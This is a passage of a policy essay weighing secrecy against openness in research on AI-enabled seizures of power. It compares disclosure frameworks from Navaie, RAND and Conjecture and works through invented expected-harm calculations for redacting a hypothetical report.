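(18 − 10) − (13 − 10) = 5 extra papers a year

These figures are invented, and the method works only if both groups would have grown equally without the agreements. The actual study found a significant increase in later research, driven by a substantial rise in researchers exploring more diverse directions. *Of Mice and Academics* also reports that openness encouraged new researchers to enter the field and did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice.

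The study is the best evidence here that restrictions keep newcomers out, because it has a comparison group and measures what people did rather than what they remembered. It is also the furthest from entrenchment research. A biologist can't run an experiment on a mouse that nobody will supply, but a lawyer who can't read a withheld threat model can still study constitutions, court records and past coups. This suggests that withholding a political argument would deter fewer people. But the lawyer may not know that the threat model exists and so can't ask for it, as a biologist could after reading about the mouse in a journal. Sharing the mice also carried no obvious risk of helping a dictator, so the study measured a benefit of openness in a case that lacked the danger withholding is supposed to prevent.

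Research on dangerous pathogens is closer in risk to research on AI-enabled entrenchment. In 1996, Congress ordered the government to list the most threatening pathogens and control their transfer. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it passed two more laws, one of which restricted who could access the listed pathogens, according to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*. The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman later suggested that such rules might hinder research on treatments and leave society more vulnerable, according to *Pathogen Security*. Their proposal does not measure whether the rules had these effects.

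Pathogens are physical materials, and a scientist can look up which ones the law covers, so any harm to research would come mainly from paperwork, cost and refused access. A newcomer to entrenchment research needs no permit but has no comparable official list to consult.

### When deterrence is the purpose

Defenders of a secrecy norm can reply that the norm is meant to keep some people away, because one careless newcomer can release an idea that everyone else has kept quiet. Even vague talk can do harm. Bakerlee and Alexanian cite a 1999 email in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that the group became aware of biological weapons only after its enemies drew attention to them by "repeatedly expressing concerns that they can be produced simply".

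They also give a deliberately contrived calculation. Suppose that one weapon design accounts for 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years, and that people will discuss it widely in ten years whatever happens. If someone publicises it today, the world is exposed to it for 30 years instead of 20. That is half as long again, so the total risk rises by:

5% × 0.5 = 2.5% of its original size

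This would be a large effect for one careless post. The calculation covers only the harm, but Bakerlee and Alexanian argue separately that discussing a specific threat often has little benefit. Better indoor air and protective equipment would help against many pathogens, and people can work on these defenses without knowing the details of any new weapon.

Newcomers can study some defences against entrenchment without seeing a detailed plan for a coup. For example, they can study how armies should buy AI systems from several suppliers, or how courts could review emergency orders. If newcomers knew this, withholding such plans would deter fewer of them. Those who want to check whether the defences would stop a particular plan would still need to see it.

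Deterrence also has to keep out careless people more than careful ones. Suppose 100 people are considering the field, 20 of whom are careless. A warning about the need for good judgement persuades half of the careful people to stay away, because they take such warnings seriously, but only a quarter of the careless ones. The field then gains 40 careful people and 15 careless ones, so 27% of newcomers are careless, compared with 20% if everyone had joined.

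Whether this is a failure depends on whether the greater danger is a single irreversible disclosure or bad advice to governments. Having 15 careless people instead of 20 makes a disclosure less likely, but the field has also lost 40 careful people who might have improved its advice. These numbers are invented. A warning that mostly deterred careless people would do better against both dangers.

Social pressure can also make people more careful without driving them out. One neuroscientist told Kempner that discussions with animal-rights activists had led researchers around the world to treat animals better, but a microbiologist in the same study avoided working with primates for fear of violent attacks. Newcomers to entrenchment research may likewise respond better to a conversation about a risky draft than to a general warning that the subject is dangerous.

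### Whether secrecy selects for care or connections

A secrecy norm selects for care if the people it keeps out would have handled sensitive work badly, and for connections if the people who get in are those with a friend who can explain the rules, share drafts and vouch for them. It can do both, because researchers presumably prefer to befriend and recommend people they consider careful.

But trusted people are not reliably careful. Bakerlee and Alexanian discourage even small, trusted groups from inventing new biological threats, partly because it is hard to tell who is trustworthy. They mention Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, and Bruce Ivins, an army scientist whom the FBI suspected of sending the anthrax letters. Both had passed official vetting, which is far more thorough than a recommendation from a friend.

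To find out which kind of selection is happening, researchers could recruit people who had filled in Forethought's form, along with readers of the 80,000 Hours guide who had considered the field and decided against it. Each person would read short descriptions of invented papers and say which they would publish, which they would withhold and whom they would consult. Judges who knew nothing about the participants would score how careful the answers were. Two years later, the researchers would check which participants had entered the field.

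If careful people had entered the field much more often than careless ones, whether or not they knew anyone in it, the norm would be working as intended. If 30% of careful people with a friend in the field had entered, compared with 5% of equally careful people without one, connections would probably be strongly affecting who enters. The results could still be hard to interpret. Friends may help people get jobs in ways unrelated to secrecy, and a field this small may not take on enough people in two years for a reliable comparison. The judges might also disagree about which answers were careful, as senior biosecurity specialists do.

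A randomised trial would give better evidence about the effect of unclear rules. Half the people who expressed interest would receive a list of safe topics and the name of someone willing to answer questions, and the other half would receive the usual reply. If more people from the first group entered the field, and they were just as careful as the entrants from the second, confusion about the rules had been keeping good researchers out.

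## Ways to withhold less, or to withhold accountably

Newcomers can use a list of safe topics to see what they can discuss freely, but researchers also have to decide how to handle work on other topics. They can reduce the drawbacks of secrecy by withholding less of that work, or by letting other people see and challenge the decision to withhold it.

Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, divide the release of research into choices about what to release, when, and to whom. A researcher who thinks one chapter of a report is dangerous can cut that chapter, publish it a year later, or show it only to certain readers, while still publishing the rest. AI researchers already make such choices for practical and commercial reasons, since few publish everything another team would need to run their systems. Whittlestone and Ovadya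 also argue that established procedures for these choices would keep laboratories from using the risk of misuse as an excuse to hoard their advances. They left the design of those procedures to later work.

### Navaie's disclosure levels

One such design appears in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University. It is for research on AI safety and alignment, not for research on political power, but much of it would transfer. It has four levels of disclosure:

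| Level | What people outside the project receive |
|---|---|
| Public | Code, data, methods of evaluation and overall results |
| Public with redactions | The same, without details that would help an attacker, and with a logged reason for the cuts |
| Controlled access | Sensitive material goes to vetted readers, who agree to terms |
| Delayed release | A notice that the work exists and why it is delayed, then the work itself once the risk has fallen |

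Navaie wants researchers to keep the evidence for a claim open even when they have to hide the dangerous material. The model is the drug industry, where companies publish the plans and results of their trials but not the recipe for making the drug. This separation is harder in research on entrenchment, because the main evidence that someone could seize power by a certain route may be a description of the route.

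Redaction limits what people can read, controlled access limits who can read it, and delay limits when. Because these limits are different, a researcher can combine them, for example by publishing most of a report now, showing the missing chapter to ten critics, and releasing that chapter in two years. Delay alone is a poor choice for accuracy, because nobody outside the project checks the work until it is released.

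Navaie also asks for more evidence when more depends on a claim. Someone exploring an early idea mainly has to label speculation as speculation, record what is uncertain and disclose conflicts of interest. Claims used to justify governance decisions must meet all the requirements, including independent checking. A threat model that a researcher shows privately to a minister would belong in this strictest group, even if few people had read it.

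### Who would decide under Navaie's procedure

A committee would meet each time someone wants to restrict a work. It would have at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert on the subject. A company could replace the outside expert with its own safety team if the relevant knowledge is proprietary, but claims about reducing catastrophic risk would still need a named external reviewer. For the highest-stakes claims, Navaie wants a standing body that keeps minutes.

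The committee has to write down and sign five findings:

1. Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale.
2. How plausible the misuse is, and how much harm it would do.
3. Whether redaction, summary or controlled access would reduce the risk.
4. Which disclosure level the committee is applying.
5. The date or condition for reconsidering the decision.

A missing finding is a reason to refuse the restriction, so the person who wants secrecy has to justify it. The committee then adds an entry to a public log. The entry gives the disclosure level, the kinds of material withheld, the date for reconsidering the restriction and the names of the members who signed, but reveals none of the restricted content.

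Anyone who disagrees can argue that the restriction is too broad, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the date for reconsidering has passed. A new committee then reviews the case, and at least half its members must have had no part in the first decision.

This procedure would do better on the four accountability tests than any of the field's current gatekeepers, and publishing its rules would give the public something to judge, as Thompson's principle requires. But up to half of the "fresh" committee can be people who made the original decision. If a committee of four included two of them and decided by majority, those two could uphold their own ruling by persuading just one newcomer. Excluding them would be fairer, though such a small field may have few independent replacements.

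The five findings all concern danger, not whether the paper is correct. A committee could follow the procedure perfectly and approve controlled access for an analysis with a serious mistake in it. The procedure also starts only when somebody proposes a restriction, so the committee never considers cases where an overconfident author publishes without asking anyone or a cautious one decides not to write the paper.

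Navaie reports no trial of the committee, the log or the appeal, but does test a scoring guide for the wider code of research practice that includes them. Navaie's team scored eight well-known alignment papers, and a second person independently scored three of them. The two sets of scores matched in 83% of 24 cases. This is modest evidence that different people can apply the guide consistently, but it does not show whether a committee would make good decisions. Navaie proposes a later trial in which a journal, funder or laboratory would adopt the code for some projects and compare them with a control group.

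Publication doesn't guarantee scrutiny either. A small pilot in the same paper looked at ten alignment papers, and none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its main claim. If the committee's outside expert also checked the analysis, a withheld paper might get a closer reading than many published ones.

### How RAND and Conjecture decide

*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes how RAND, an American policy research organisation, handles information from its own biosecurity research. RAND screens every project, including those whose researchers see no danger. The lead researcher fills in a short form to go with the proposal. The form usually takes less than 30 minutes, and a researcher who expects no hazard answers only one question, provided RAND's leaders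 agree.

The team must complete a second form, which takes about an hour, within eight weeks of starting the project and before it is half finished. The team repeats both forms before publication, in case the work has produced an unexpected hazard. On the first form, the team also describes what good the information could do, including benefits unrelated to the hazard.

The researchers score the likelihood and the consequences of misuse, each from 1 to 5. A grid converts the two scores into one of four recommendations: publish normally, publish without the hazardous details, share the results only with people who need them, or don't do the research. For example, a project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences would go ahead, but the published version would omit its methods and sensitive data.

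RAND's leaders make the final decision, though they can ask a review board that includes outside experts for advice. Atanda and colleagues recommend giving researchers a way to offer feedback, but do not describe a way to appeal. They suggest that institutions may wish to keep internal logs and consider publishing anonymised case summaries or statistics. Outsiders therefore have no right to learn that a particular restriction exists. The team tried out its questions in a tabletop exercise and on existing RAND projects, but does not report whether the resulting decisions were good.

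Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers information that could speed up the development of highly capable AI. It sorts projects into secret, private and public. A secret project has a written list of everyone who knows about it, while a private one is open to looser groups, such as the whole company. The policy makes secrecy easy to obtain, because anyone can ask to make a new project secret and the company's "infohazard coordinator", its chief executive Connor Leahy, has to justify refusing.

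Under Conjecture's policy, a private project can be published only if every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. Conjecture was still recruiting those outsiders when it released the policy. Members of a secret project can object when somebody proposes telling another person, but the coordinator makes the final decision.

Conjecture justified the small circles with some arithmetic. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is:

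0.99³⁰ = 74%

If each person is only 95% reliable, the figure falls to 21%. The calculation is a good argument against telling everyone in a company, but each person left out is one fewer who might find a mistake.

The company chose to keep whole projects secret instead of individual ideas, because staff can keep track of a few large secrets more easily than many small ones. It accepted that this would hide more than necessary. It also asked staff to share secrets by word of mouth where possible, which makes leaks less likely but leaves later reviewers with little to examine. Closed review works better with a written record of objections and replies.

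Readers found other problems. One commenter on Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* expected outside advisers to take months over decisions that should take days, and suggested getting them to promise an answer within a month. The same commenter worried that a chief executive who alone knew every secret would have nobody to discuss the company's strategy with, and proposed that two people know everything. Another pointed out that a secret becomes harder to disclose as more people learn it, because everyone on the project has to agree.

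Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, criticises Conjecture's policy for letting the coordinator decide how to classify information and for not holding the coordinator accountable for errors. The first criticism is a little too strong, because Conjecture did list examples, such as code that trains AI systems faster. The second is mostly right, because the policy has no penalty for needless secrecy, although the next person in line would investigate if colleagues suspected Leahy of leaking a secret on purpose. Kembery considers these gaps understandable because there were few precedents, and wants more companies to publish their policies so that outsiders can compare them.

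| | Navaie | Atanda and colleagues, for RAND | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Publish unless a committee signs five findings | Screen every project | Keep a project secret if someone asks |
| Who decides | A committee of the author and outsiders | The organisation's leaders | The coordinator and project members |
| Who may object | Anyone, after the decision | Researchers can give feedback, with no appeal described | Project members, and outside advisers before publication |
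| What outsiders learn | What kind of material is restricted, until when, and who signed | Perhaps anonymised summaries or statistics | The policy, and that secrets exist if they ask directly |

RAND's screening is the only one of these measures that would reliably catch an author who had not thought about danger. Only Navaie's appeal lets an outsider challenge a decision. The field could easily borrow one rule from Conjecture, whose policy does not apply to information that is merely bad for the company's reputation. Outsiders can't check whether staff follow this rule, but an employee who knows it can refuse to hide an embarrassing result.

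### Which costs the rules reduce

Secrecy can leave errors uncorrected, make decisions unaccountable, arouse suspicion and keep newcomers and critics away. Each rule helps with some of these problems more than others.

| Rule | Main cost it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Redact instead of withholding everything | Uncorrected errors, lost newcomers | Errors in the missing part |
| Give vetted critics access | Uncorrected errors | Critics without contacts stay out |
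| Put outsiders on the committee | Unaccountable decisions | The organisation may choose friendly ones |
| Require written findings | Unaccountable decisions | The paper itself may still be wrong |
| Keep a public log | Suspicion, unaccountable decisions | Nobody can compare an entry with the secret |
| Name the people who sign | Unaccountable decisions | They may become too cautious |
| Set a date for reconsidering | Errors that would otherwise last for years | Damage done before that date |
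| Allow appeals | Unaccountable decisions | Challengers can't read what they are challenging |

Newcomers gain the least from these measures. They can read redacted work and learn from a log that more exists and whom to ask about it, but controlled access usually goes to people someone already trusts. A careful lawyer with no contacts in the field would need a published way to apply for access, with criteria that don't depend on a recommendation.

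The log has the most awkward side effect because it can draw attention to the withheld work. An entry might read "Analysis of emergency powers, controlled access, reconsider in 2028", followed by the names of two constitutional lawyers. This would reassure citizens that somebody made a decision and will review it, but a would-be autocrat could also learn which subject specialists find alarming and whose computers might contain the details. Conjecture was worried enough about this kind of attention to treat even its interest in a known training technique as hazardous, and it advised staff to avoid hinting at secrets in most conversations.

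The committee can make a log less revealing by using broad categories and publishing entries in batches, so that nobody can connect an entry with a recent meeting or grant. But vaguer entries are harder to appeal against, because someone who reads only "political analysis, restricted" can't argue that the restriction is too broad. The committee could reserve vague entries for cases where the subject itself is sensitive, and describe the rest in more detail. A sentence explaining the restriction should also help, since people in the experiments on local government accepted closed decisions more readily when officials gave their reasons.

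The first group to keep a log may also look more secretive than groups that withhold just as much without recording it. Navaie recognises a similar difficulty with the whole code, because a laboratory that adopts it alone takes on burdens that its competitors avoid. Navaie proposes that journals, funders or regulators require it of everyone. In entrenchment research, a few funders could probably do this by making a log a condition of their grants, though this would also give them more influence over the field.

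Committees also take time. Suppose the field has 40 researchers who each write two papers a year, and every paper needs two reviewers besides its author. That makes 160 reviews a year, or four per researcher. If a short form like RAND's showed that only one paper in ten needed a committee, the total would fall to 16. These figures are invented, but the form would save a lot of time whenever most papers are harmless. Recruiting reviewers from other fields would spread the work further and bring in people with different assumptions.

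Small groups would still struggle. Navaie warns that extra paperwork and checking could favour established organisations and shut out researchers with fewer resources, and proposes funding and shared tools to help those researchers. At the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), Jamie Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative likewise said that controlled-access systems for biological AI tools would cost a lot of money, which independent academics and small start-ups don't have, and that governments would need to help pay.

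Committees can also be too cautious. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a company that makes synthetic DNA, told the same workshop about a study with Microsoft, which found that AI tools could alter protein sequences enough to get past some of DNA companies' screening. Reviewers disagreed widely about what was safe to publish. Diggans said that the most cautious reviewers can have outsized influence, because authors keep removing material until everyone is satisfied.

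Other reviews have gone more smoothly. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which builds AI models of proteins, said its reviewers agreed fairly easily. He thought this might be because the company had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks. At the American Society for Microbiology, a standing committee examines papers that others could misuse. According to Michael Imperiale's account in the National Academies proceedings, the society has asked authors for changes but has not rejected any paper on safety or security grounds. The committee may be sensibly restrained, or authors with the most alarming results may never submit them.

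Navaie does not say how a divided committee should decide. A majority vote would stop one anxious member from blocking publication, and the committee could add that member's objection to the confidential record. Reviewers of political research may find it harder to follow Sofroniew's advice, because the field is mostly about events that have not happened. They can still ask which step in a paper would help somebody, and how, before voting to remove it.

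### A worked example

Imagine a report on how a small group could use AI to take control of a government. It contains a general argument that the danger is real, a list of weaknesses in existing institutions, and a detailed scenario of how someone might exploit them. The author has four options:

- **Full publication:** release all three parts.
- **Redaction:** release the argument and the list, but remove the scenario.
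- **Controlled access:** announce that the report exists and show all of it to ten vetted readers.
- **Silence:** tell nobody.

All the numbers that follow are invented. They show the structure of the choice and estimate nothing about any real report.

Suppose that publishing the argument would cause 1 unit of expected harm through misuse, and publishing the list would cause 4. Publishing the scenario has a 1% chance of enabling a seizure of power that would not otherwise happen and would do 2,000 units of harm. The scenario's expected harm is 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 units, which brings the whole report's to 25. If each of the ten vetted readers has a 1% chance of leaking the report, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. A leak is as harmful as publication, so controlled access has an expected misuse harm of 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 units.

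| Option | Misuse | Uncorrected errors | Unaccountable decisions | Suspicion | Lost newcomers and critics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Redaction | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | **12** |
| Controlled access | 2.5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 18.5 |
| Silence | 0 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 24 |

Silence arouses little suspicion because outsiders don't know the report exists, but it leaves the most errors uncorrected because nobody else reads it. With these numbers, redaction does the least total harm.

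Withholding more of a work is worthwhile when it reduces the expected harm from misuse by more than it adds to the costs of secrecy. Removing the scenario adds 3 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 7 units of secrecy costs. If *q* is the chance that the scenario enables a seizure of power, the author should remove it when:

*q* × 2,000 > 7, or *q* > 0.35%

The author can only guess at *q*, so it is worth trying other values while leaving everything else unchanged.

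| Chance that the scenario enables a seizure of power | Full publication | Redaction | Controlled access | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | **7** | 12 | 16.7 | 24 |
| 1% | 25 | **12** | 18.5 | 24 |
| 5% | 105 | **12** | 26.5 | 24 |

If *q* is 0.1%, the author should publish everything. Above 0.35%, redaction is the best option, and above 3.75%, even publishing nothing is better than showing the full report to ten people who might leak it. The total for redaction doesn't depend on *q*, because the redacted report leaves out the scenario. An author who is very unsure about one part of a report can therefore avoid most of the risk by removing that part.

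A scoring grid like RAND's could miss the first of these changes. Atanda and colleagues warn that such grids can put chances of 0.01% and 1% in the same category, despite the hundredfold difference. A committee using one might treat *q* = 0.1% and *q* = 1% alike, even though full publication is better at 0.1% and redaction is better at 1%. For rare but severe harms, Atanda and colleagues advise careful judgement, which may include calculating the expected harm directly.

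Combining two disclosure levels could do better still. If the author published the redacted report and also showed the scenario to the ten vetted readers, the risk of a leak would add 0.1 × 20 = 2 units of expected harm. Showing them the scenario would be worthwhile if their criticism, and the knowledge that somebody independent had seen it, reduced the harm from secrecy by more than 2 units.

An accountable procedure doesn't make up for choosing the wrong level. If a committee, a log and an appeal reduced the harm from unaccountable decisions under controlled access from 3 to 1, and the harm from suspicion from 4 to 2, the total would fall from 18.5 to 14.5, before counting the committee's time. Redaction would still be better, at 12.

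The example doesn't count any misuse that the report might prevent by prompting repairs. Counting it would strengthen the case for releasing at least the list of weaknesses.

As in the earlier calculation about waiting, if the figure for the harm of a seizure of power is large enough, it would favour secrecy at almost any value of *q*. Instead of debating that figure, the author could find out whether a plotter would learn anything new from the scenario, for instance by running the earlier test with former officials.
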